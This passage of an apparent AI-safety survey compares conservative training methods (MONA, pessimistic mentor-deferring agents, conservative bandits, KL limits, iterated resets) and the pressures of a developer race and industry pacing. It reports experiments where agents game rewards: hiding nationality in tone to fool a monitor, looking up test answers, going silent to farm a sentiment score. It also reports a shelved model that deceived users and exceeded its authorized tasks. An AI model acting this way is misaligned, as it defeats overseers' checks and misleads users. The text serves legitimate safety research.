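MONA also worked with language models. In the programming experiment, it produced a lower measured score than ordinary training but better programs. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner got around this by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and basing its decision on the tone. The MONA learner scored about as well as possible without knowing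 nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence anything after the current step. But the agent can still find a bad action that earns an immediate reward, such as writing a program that just looks up the expected test answers. It can also mislead the overseer about an action's merits, or keep bad habits from earlier training. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself.

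The guarantee also requires that approval not depend on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because doing so improved the frozen model's decisions.

An agent trained with MONA can outperform an expert if the overseer rates each action by how well the expert would do after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward from every situation. In the ten-step task, the expert would have some chance of success after a right choice and none after a wrong one, so an agent trained on accurate ratings would always choose correctly and raise the success rate from 35% to 100%.

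That way of rating actions fails if the seventh step needs a move no expert makes. The expert would fail if they continued from any earlier step, so every action in the first six steps gets a rating of zero. The overseer can instead predict how well the agent itself would do after each action, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right approach in many cases. The agent could then learn the unfamiliar move if the overseer recognizes its value when the agent proposes it.

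An agent trained with MONA can't learn a move whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, because the move's foresight surprised even experts. They introduced the method for future systems and advised against using it on those of early 2025, whose mistakes were still fairly easy to detect.

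Human overseers are also expensive, so developers would probably train a model to predict their approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox, using a model trained to tell intended play from cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the result may reflect short training more than a flaw in learned approval.

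### Deferring to a mentor

An overseer who approves a harmful action by mistake gives a MONA agent a reason to take it. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* avoids actions that might turn out badly even if nobody has thought of the danger. It works as follows:

1. The agent keeps many models of how the world works and weights them by how plausible they are, given what it has seen.
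2. It selects the most plausible models until they make up a fraction f of the total weight, such as 95%.
3. It rates each plan by its expected reward under the least favorable of these models, and picks the plan with the best rating.
4. It draws a guess from its beliefs about how well its human mentor would do. If the guess beats the plan's rating by more than a random margin, or if every plan is rated zero, the mentor chooses the action.

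Let E be any event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − f) / (c · w)

where w is the weight the agent initially gives to the true model of the world, and c depends on E. Nobody has to describe E, or even think of it. It only has to be an event that a computer could recognize from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory.

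The proof relies on an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which the agent never gets any reward. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds, so the imaginary world's weight stays a fixed fraction, c, of the real one's. If f is high enough, the agent always takes the imaginary world into account. Any plan that causes E then has a rating of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or defers to its mentor.

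The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, it needs an f of 99.99999% to be 99% sure of never being the first to cause E. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could help by raising the weight of the true model before the agent takes over.

The theorem applies to good events too. If the first cure of a disease is as easy to describe as the first accident of some kind, an agent too pessimistic to cause the accident is also too pessimistic to produce the cure before its mentor does. As f approaches 100%, it also becomes almost certain that the agent never takes an action its mentor would never take, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent wouldn't make the unfamiliar move at step seven.

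The agent can still take the mentor's actions more or less often than the mentor does. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 point while tails earns half a point. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever its level of pessimism. So it can outperform the mentor using only actions the mentor might take.

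Computers can run this agent only with very simple sets of models. The guarantee that it eventually matches its mentor has no time limit, and it assumes that the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor from the start.

That assumption may be hard to do without. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that the agent can ask less and less often and still be safe if the mentor's behavior is of a kind it could learn in a setting without catastrophes. They judge an agent by its chance of getting through all rounds without a catastrophe, since small risks accumulate. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) likewise aims for an agent that avoids catastrophe nearly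 as well as its mentor over its whole lifetime.

### Risking a fixed share of the baseline

Many mistakes are merely expensive, and a company may be willing to pay for some of them in order to find something better. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its web page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. (In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to discover.) They require that, at every time t,

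X(1) + … + X(t) ≥ (1 − α) · [ X₀(1) + … + X₀(t) ]

where X is the agent's reward in each round, X₀ is what the default option would have earned, and α is the share the company is willing to risk.

The agent builds up a budget and spends it on experiments. Suppose the usual page earns 50 cents per visitor and α is 10%, so the company needs an average of at least 45 cents. Each visitor to the usual page adds 5 cents to the budget. Each visitor to a new page that earns nothing uses up 45 cents, the amount that nine visitors to the usual page add. A new page that earns 60 cents adds 15 cents per visitor, so a successful experiment soon pays for others. The agent tries the most promising page if a cautious estimate shows that the budget will stay above zero, and otherwise shows the usual page.

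With high probability, this agent always meets the requirement. Over n rounds with K alternatives, its total loss compared with always choosing the best option is at most on the order of

√(n·K·L) + K·L / (α·μ₀)

where μ₀ is the default's average reward and L grows only logarithmically with n. An unconstrained learner may lose about as much as the first term anyway. The second term is the price of caution. It doubles if the company halves α, but it hardly grows with time, so the cost per round shrinks toward zero. Wu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

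The agent may try any option on its list, including ones nobody has tried before. But the requirement protects only the reward the company measures, so a page that tricks visitors into buying things would pass. It also works only if an experiment can lose no more than one round's revenue, so a budget of 45 cents would not protect against an experiment that destroys the company.

Actions with delayed effects make the budget harder to manage. As *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, returning to the default policy may not immediately add to the budget. For example, a factory that goes back to its usual process after a bad experiment may first have to use up spoiled materials.

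Safe policy improvement avoids live experiments by learning from past records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method that copies the old policy where the records leave too much doubt and improves on it elsewhere. The method resembles pessimism in offline learning, but it falls back on the old policy's behavior. Suppose doctors have given dose A 500 times, dose B 400 times and dose C three times. The learner keeps giving C as rarely as the doctors did and moves the remaining patients to whichever of A and B worked better. The new policy should do at least as well as the old one, but if C is the best dose, the learner can't discover that. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the learner has to infer the old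 policy from the records, and reports little loss in performance.

The right amount of caution can change over time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated landscape where the risk of harm varies with the season. With a fixed penalty for side effects, the agent did more harm in summer and barely moved in winter. An agent that adjusted its caution as it went did less harm in summer and explored more in winter, while keeping violations at a target rate.

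### A KL limit around an uncertain imitator

Baselines and budgets compare an agent's results with the demonstrator's. A KL limit instead compares the agent's behavior, usually with that of an imperfect model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues show that relying on such a model is riskiest in unfamiliar situations.

A careful imitator is uncertain about what people would do in situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to many kinds of behavior. One possible model of the demonstrator behaves normally until some unprecedented event, then does whatever gets the most reward. Until the event, this model fits the data exactly as well as the ordinary model it copies, so the imitator can discount it only for being more complicated. If describing the extra behavior takes 20 bits, the model keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the ordinary model's weight. An agent that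 waits for the event and then maximizes reward may therefore use only about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator over its lifetime.

The pessimistic agent considers a very similar possibility, that the world changes after an unprecedented event, so it avoids causing such an event. An agent with a KL limit can instead exploit the event.

More training data hardly helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this lets the safe KL limit grow only extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Their theorem is about an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so they also tested part of the argument on a real language model.

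In the experiment, the model Mixtral played a student, and an agent based on the same model played the teacher. A small program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which reliably earned half a point. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences, but further silence then became more likely under Mixtral too, so each later one used very little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy with moderate success.

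In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the unmodified model's teaching was rated better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. A behavior that uses 10 nats should appear about once in 22,000 conversations sampled from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent was probably much further from real people than from Mixtral's model of them.

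A per-token KL limit can hide this. Spread over the whole conversation, 20 nats is less than 0.08 nats per token, which sounds strict. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total limit, the 20-nat agent was silent for an even larger share of the time. They recommend that developers track total divergence instead.

The experiment is small, with three agents at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned too little. Learning to stay silent is also a bad result but not a disastrous one. But the experiment shows that an agent can find simple behavior to which a model still assigns some probability and make it routine.

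Cohen and colleagues call their remedy "don't do anything I mightn't do". It measures the KL limit from the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2021, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0%, 1% and 3%, the imitator gives it zero, and any finite KL limit forbids it. If the true demonstrator is one of the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. It follows that

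KL(agent ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ demonstrator)

so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the real person.

This caution also discourages some good actions. If the three models put the probability of a useful action at 20%, 30% and 40%, and 30% is correct, always taking that action uses 1.6 nats instead of 1.2. When the models disagree too much, the agent may have no acceptable action and have to ask for help. The probability of asking approaches zero, but the proven rate is slow enough that the probability could still be around 1% after a million steps.

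The remedy also has no practical version yet. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability among them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe could occur, since all the models might miss the same possibility. They expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best performance possible. It still forbids any action the demonstrator would never take, however useful.

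*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a related method that is easier to run. It draws an answer from one of several models and averages the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that answer. It then divides this by the average across all the models to get the probability of accepting the answer. With three models and s set to 2, the method never accepts an answer to which two models assign zero probability. If the three models assign probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, it accepts the answer 83% of the time. If it accepts nothing after a set number of tries, the system gives no answer. This protects users as long as enough of the models are safe, but it doesn't search for better answers than the models usually give.

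### Small steps from a moving starting point

A developer can also let an agent move a short distance from its demonstrators, treat the result as the new base distribution, and repeat. Each round looks cautious, but the limits multiply. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes any action at most ten times as likely, so after ten rounds

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / 0.1¹⁰ = 10,000,000,000 · D(a)

where D(a) is the action's probability under the original demonstrators. An action they take once in ten billion times can become certain. If the score stays the same, ten rounds at q = 0.1 produce exactly the same agent as one round at q = 0.0000000001.

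The departures that KL penalties allow add up in the same way. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training works perfectly in each round, ten rounds with a strong penalty have the same effect as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong. With a penalty constant of 1, one round raises a 0.1% success rate to only 0.27%, but ten rounds raise it to 96%.

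They also prove that the shortfall from the highest possible reward after t such rounds, with a constant of 1, is at most

ln(C) / t

where C is the average number of tries the base model needs to produce a best answer. If C is 100, about 92 rounds are enough to get within 0.05 of the maximum. If C is a million, it takes about 276. So even a strict limit in each round eventually allows behavior that was extremely rare at the start, and if the reward is wrong, that behavior may be harmful.

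Developers already reset the starting point in this way, mainly to improve performance. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL penalty can come to dominate training and slow it down, so its method periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model in training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that resets with strong penalties also prevent a problem that can occur with a fixed reference, where training drives the probability of the best answer close to zero even while the average reward rises, and recovery can take extremely long.

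Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can also keep the reward model more accurate by leading training toward answers whose scores don't depend on small details. They got better results by encouraging such answers directly, without a KL penalty. But they haven't shown that their method avoids answers that are consistently wrong.

Repeated resets keep the safety advantage of familiar behavior only if people study each new behavior before making it the next starting point.

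Small steps make such a review more useful. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 cases after each round, and each round makes a harmful action ten times as likely.

| Rounds completed | Probability of the harmful action | Expected sightings in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 10,000 |

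The reviewers would almost certainly see the action by the seventh round, while the agent still took it only once in 1,000 times. If the developer had made the whole change at once, the reviewers would have found in their first review that the agent always took it. But the method works only if the reviewers recognize the harm when they see it and review the agent where it can't cause a disaster. It can't protect against an action that is irreversible the first time the agent takes it.

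### How the six compare

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking results before use | The result meets the formal requirement | A correct requirement, a sound checker and a contained search | Few tasks qualify |
| Approving actions in advance (MONA) | Training gives the agent no reason to set up later rewards | Small steps, and approval that ignores results | Good moves that nobody can foresee |
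| Deferring to a mentor | The agent is probably never the first to cause a given event | A safe mentor, and a true model among those considered | Unprecedented successes |
| Protecting a share of the baseline | Measured reward stays above a set level | A score that captures the harm, and no ruinous experiments | Slower exploration |
| KL limit around a cautious imitator | The agent is at least as close to the demonstrator as to the imitator | The true demonstrator among the plausible models | Requests for help, and all actions the demonstrator would never take |
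| Small steps with resets | Each round changes behavior only a little | Reviewers who catch harm between rounds | Time for review |

Deferring to a mentor and staying near a cautious imitator have the strongest guarantees against dangers nobody has thought of. But they are the only two methods that no one can yet run on a powerful system, and both rule out the new move at step seven if they are set to be cautious enough. The other four can allow that move, but they rely on a person, a checker or a score to detect when something is wrong.

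For a proof, a formal check is clearly the best choice, since it takes little effort and allows any method of reasoning. For work that people can judge in advance but can't formally check, MONA gives up less than the pessimistic agent, because its overseer can approve an action that has no precedent. Protecting a share of the baseline's performance suits frequent, low-stakes decisions such as choosing a web page. It would be unsuitable for running a power station, where one failed experiment could do far more damage than the budget allows.

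## Whether cautious systems would be outcompeted

Caution can lower a system's peak performance, raise its training cost or slow its deployment. Lower peak performance is the hardest to make up for. If a job requires an unfamiliar move that an agent isn't allowed to make, the agent will fail however much its developer spends. A higher training cost matters less to a rich developer, who can pay more to match a rival.

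A developer who releases every model six weeks late stays six weeks behind its rivals, unless each model helps to build the next, in which case the delays add up. Suppose a generation takes six months, and a cautious developer adds six weeks of checks before using each new model for research. In 30 months, a rival without those checks completes five generations and the cautious developer completes four.

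### Whether the dangerous system arrives first

Wei Dai objected to Cohen's organization of imitators mainly because of the cost of training them. An imitator can only do what people would do, so it has to model them in detail whatever its job is. An agent trained by reward needs to model people only as closely as its job requires, which for many jobs is hardly at all. Dai added that an imitator wastes resources on human quirks, such as typical slips and irrelevant memories, because its designers don't know which details they can safely leave out. It also needs a lot of expensive data about people.

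He concluded that a dangerous reward-seeker could arrive well before imitators accurate enough to trust, because he thought killing everyone probably doesn't require a very accurate model of people.

Cohen replied that an imitator only has to predict a few people in the situations it will face. An imitator that checks videos for anything suspicious doesn't have to predict how those people would run a spy agency. A reward-seeker has to predict what would happen under many plans, including those it rejects. Cohen also argued that taking over the world means outwitting people, so a reward-seeker would need a good model of how they think strategically. He conceded that reward-seekers need far less data and intelligence than imitators for chess, and somewhat less for driving.

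Dai was willing to grant the point about strategy, but said values were different because a safe imitator has to get people's values right, while a dangerous agent only has to know that people would oppose it. Cohen thought moderate errors would be tolerable, since complete indifference to human life would be an extreme mistake in a model of a person.

Cohen also thought a careful team with enough computing power could win the race. Suppose a reward-seeker needs more training to become able to take over the world than an AI needs to learn to predict people. If the careful team has f times the computing power of its most advanced reckless rival, it could be running roughly f imitators by the time the rival's agent becomes dangerous, and more if it stopped training and used those computers too. Dai pointed out that the reckless team could sell cheap reward-seekers for jobs that don't involve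 modeling people and buy more computers with the money. Cohen agreed that this was a good point.

Dai's argument fits Go and simulated driving, where AlphaGo Zero and Gigaflow needed no human examples. It fits language models less well, because their developers started with imitation and added reward training later. That order supports Cohen's view that a generally capable agent needs a good model of people. But it also gives the careful team very little time, because anyone who has an imitator can use it as the starting point for a reward-seeker. Dai also asked for accurate imitation of people's values in rare, high-stakes situations, and no one has shown that a base model achieves this.

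### Whether closeness is for performance or safety

In 2022 Johnston asked whether developers penalize a language model for straying from human text because the penalty makes the model work better or because it makes the model safer. The answer matters because a developer under commercial pressure will keep a penalty that improves the product but may drop one that only makes it safer.

| Case | What happens as the developer weakens the penalty | Likely effect of competition |
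|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | The model stops working well before it can do anything dangerous | Even a reckless developer gets a harmless failure |
| Compatible incentives | The model could become dangerous, but its output gets worse for users long before that | Developers keep the penalty for their own benefit |
| Conflicting incentives | The model becomes more useful and more dangerous together | Developers weaken the penalty |

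Which case applies depends partly on what the developer rewards. Suppose a model has learned to write books as people do, and its developer rewards it for books with a cheerful tone. Tone is a property of the text, so the model controls it completely. With the right penalty, the ideal result is

P(book | the book is cheerful)

which is the spread of cheerful books that people would have written. Anyone who knows human books can predict roughly what these will be like.

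Now suppose the developer rewards the model for persuading a random reader of the book's thesis, and human books do this 1% of the time. The reader's opinion is outside the model's control. If the developer penalizes every failure heavily enough, the ideal result is

P(book | the book is certain to persuade)

which may be very different from the human books that happened to persuade someone. In Johnston's example, every book argues that the sky is blue. That is harmless, but a model that has to find an unusual way to control something in the world may find a dangerous one.

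Johnston then looked at a few experiments. In one, Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write code that compiles. Without a penalty, much more of its code compiled after training, but the programs became much shorter and simpler. Adding a penalty kept them nearly as long as before, though less of the code compiled than without it. Paulus, Xiong and Socher found that a summarizing model could raise its score without its summaries becoming more readable or relevant.

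Johnston concluded that developers chose the size of the penalty more often to improve performance than to improve safety. The experiments were very weak evidence that the incentives for performance and safety are compatible, since unpenalized models scored higher but produced output that nobody wanted. Johnston warned that much more capable systems might behave differently.

Later practice supports Johnston's reading of developers' motives. *Scaling Up RL* reset the reference point of its KL penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues trained without the penalty, both to get a better model. Staying close still helps when the score is imperfect, but much less when a computer checks the answers. So in mathematics and programming, the incentive to improve a model probably conflicts with caution whenever the model can do harm that the tests don't detect.

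### How rivals change the caution a team chooses

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled conflicting incentives in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of caution s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest

c − s

wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

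A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams have skills of 3 and 2.6, each knows the other's skill, and e is 1. If the leader chose a caution of 0.6, the other team could win with any caution below 0.2, and it would do so because even a small chance of winning safely is better for it than losing. The leader therefore limits its caution to its lead of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the leader could choose a caution of 0.8, because losing to a leader that cautious would be as good for the other team as winning with a caution of 0.4. The chance of disaster would then be 20%.

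In general, the caution that teams choose depends on what they know.

| What each team knows | Caution it chooses (never more than 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | μ / (e·n) |
| Only its own skill | c / (1 + e·(n − 1)) |
| Everyone's skill | For the leader, its lead over the second team divided by e |

With e at 1, and averaging over all the skills the teams might have, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

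| Teams and weight of skill | Know nobody's skill | Know their own skill | Know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams raise the risk because the leader's lead is likely to be smaller. Giving skill more weight lowers it, because the gaps between teams widen and cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. Knowing other teams' skills usually raises the risk, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead, but it can also lower it. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if each knows both teams' skills.

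The model assumes that caution always slows a team down. But when staying fairly close to demonstrators improves the product, a developer has no reason to give up that much caution, however many rivals it has.

The teams in the model also can't make binding agreements. If two teams both had to choose full caution, the more skilled one would win and there would be no disaster. Before learning how skilled they were, both teams would prefer this. But a team that then learned it was slightly behind could win by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it.

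### How small the handicap has to be

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the outcome depends entirely on the first team to finish. Christiano has considered a more gradual contest, in which a safe system only needs to be nearly as capable and cheap as unsafe ones, so that a modest amount of cooperation can make up the difference.

Part of his case is the strategy-stealing assumption, which he set out in 2019. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could do too. So if people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence, which they can use for whatever they later decide they want.

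How much ground cautious people lose depends on how much caution slows their growth. Suppose they start with 99% of all resources, and reckless people grow theirs by 10% a year. If caution reduces growth to 9.5%, the cautious still have 98% of all resources after a century. If it reduces growth to 5%, they have slightly less than half by then.

Christiano also discusses ways the assumption could fail. People may not know how to make an aligned AI that is as good at gaining influence as an unaligned one. An AI might manipulate people into changing what they want. People have more to defend because they need food, air and a livable planet, which an AI may not. An AI that doesn't mind destruction may be better able to make threats.

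The first problem is especially serious for distributional conservatism. If a reckless AI succeeds by doing something no person has ever done, a system that only does what its demonstrators might do can't copy it. The cautious side would have to respond with familiar actions on a larger scale. That could work against a new kind of computer attack if thousands of imitators can find and repair the weak points by ordinary methods, but not if the only defense were also unprecedented.

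### Proposals for shared limits

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that all leading developers accept the same limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to pass each limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

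*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about five months after that model.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal eight days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want to limit how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argue that without shared rules, cautious developers will fall behind. Constantin points out that they didn't say who would check compliance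 or what would happen to a developer who broke the rules. Altman and Brockman don't want to end competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with driving progress, giving people choices and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal but objected to relying on pretraining loss. If developers limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. A limit on loss could also stop the wrong model, since GPT-4.5 would have reached it before the more capable o3. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

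His objection matters particularly for distributional conservatism. A limit on loss restricts imitation but leaves developers free to train models to depart from imitation. A supporter of distributional conservatism would want nearly the opposite, with better imitators and strict limits on reward training. The two approaches are compatible only if the main goal is to slow AI down by any method.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow AI progress. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress,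 so a year's progress would take nearly two years. The slowdown might be smaller if developers moved money from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) favor the limit despite two concerns. They think it plausible that reward training could already turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that abandoned the limit could use them to catch up very quickly. But they argue that a delay is useful even if developers later recover some of the lost progress, and that developers could add rules for reward training once they had a first standard.

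Measuring loss fairly would take some work. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,080 nats. If one company splits the document into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6 nats. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one. They propose having auditors inspect the training methods and data.

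The race model gives a reason to want limits soon after companies publish their figures. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures show competitors more clearly where it stands, though he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify this. In the model with two teams and μ at 4, the chance of disaster is 8% when each team knows only its own skill and 23% when they also know each other's. An enforced limit could lower the risk by more than this increase, but publishing figures without a limit might make the race more dangerous.

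Agreement among American companies may not be enough either. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. He considers America's lead over China far too short for that, so he expects the slowdown to require an international agreement.

### What companies have already paid for caution

OpenAI has slowed itself down several times without such an agreement. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Constantin quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that the September pause came "at a real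 competitive cost".

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

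Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic's capability scores rose by about three points every six weeks, which is roughly the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A leading company could therefore lose its lead through such a delay, though six weeks is short compared with the years of slowdown Lifland wants.

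Caution can help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has several times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that many people joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and argues that it can counteract the commercial race to the bottom.

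Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is very weak evidence because it covers only a few hours of trading.

These cases contradict the strongest version of the competitiveness argument, in which a company never accepts a disadvantage because its rivals would overtake it. But the pauses lasted about two weeks at most, and the companies that paused were among the leaders, which could pause with the least risk of falling behind. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki's position in September was that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but can't solve the problem alone. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been partly a commercial decision, because customers don't want an agent that deceives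 them or goes beyond its instructions. Johnston would call that a case of compatible incentives.

None of these decisions tests distributional conservatism directly. The September pause was about containing a model, and Anthropic's delay is mainly about security and alignment. The August pause comes closest, since it affected reinforcement learning, but a model whose training stops for two weeks and then resumes unchanged can end up just as far from human behavior. The decisions show that companies will sometimes release a system late, but not whether customers would accept one that stays permanently close to what people do.

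A developer could test whether cautious systems would be outcompeted by training two agents from the same base model with the same budget. Only one would have a strict limit on its total divergence from trusted people's behavior over a whole task. The developer could then offer both at cost for work such as bookkeeping, programming and drug research, and record which one customers chose for each job and how often each agent caused harm.
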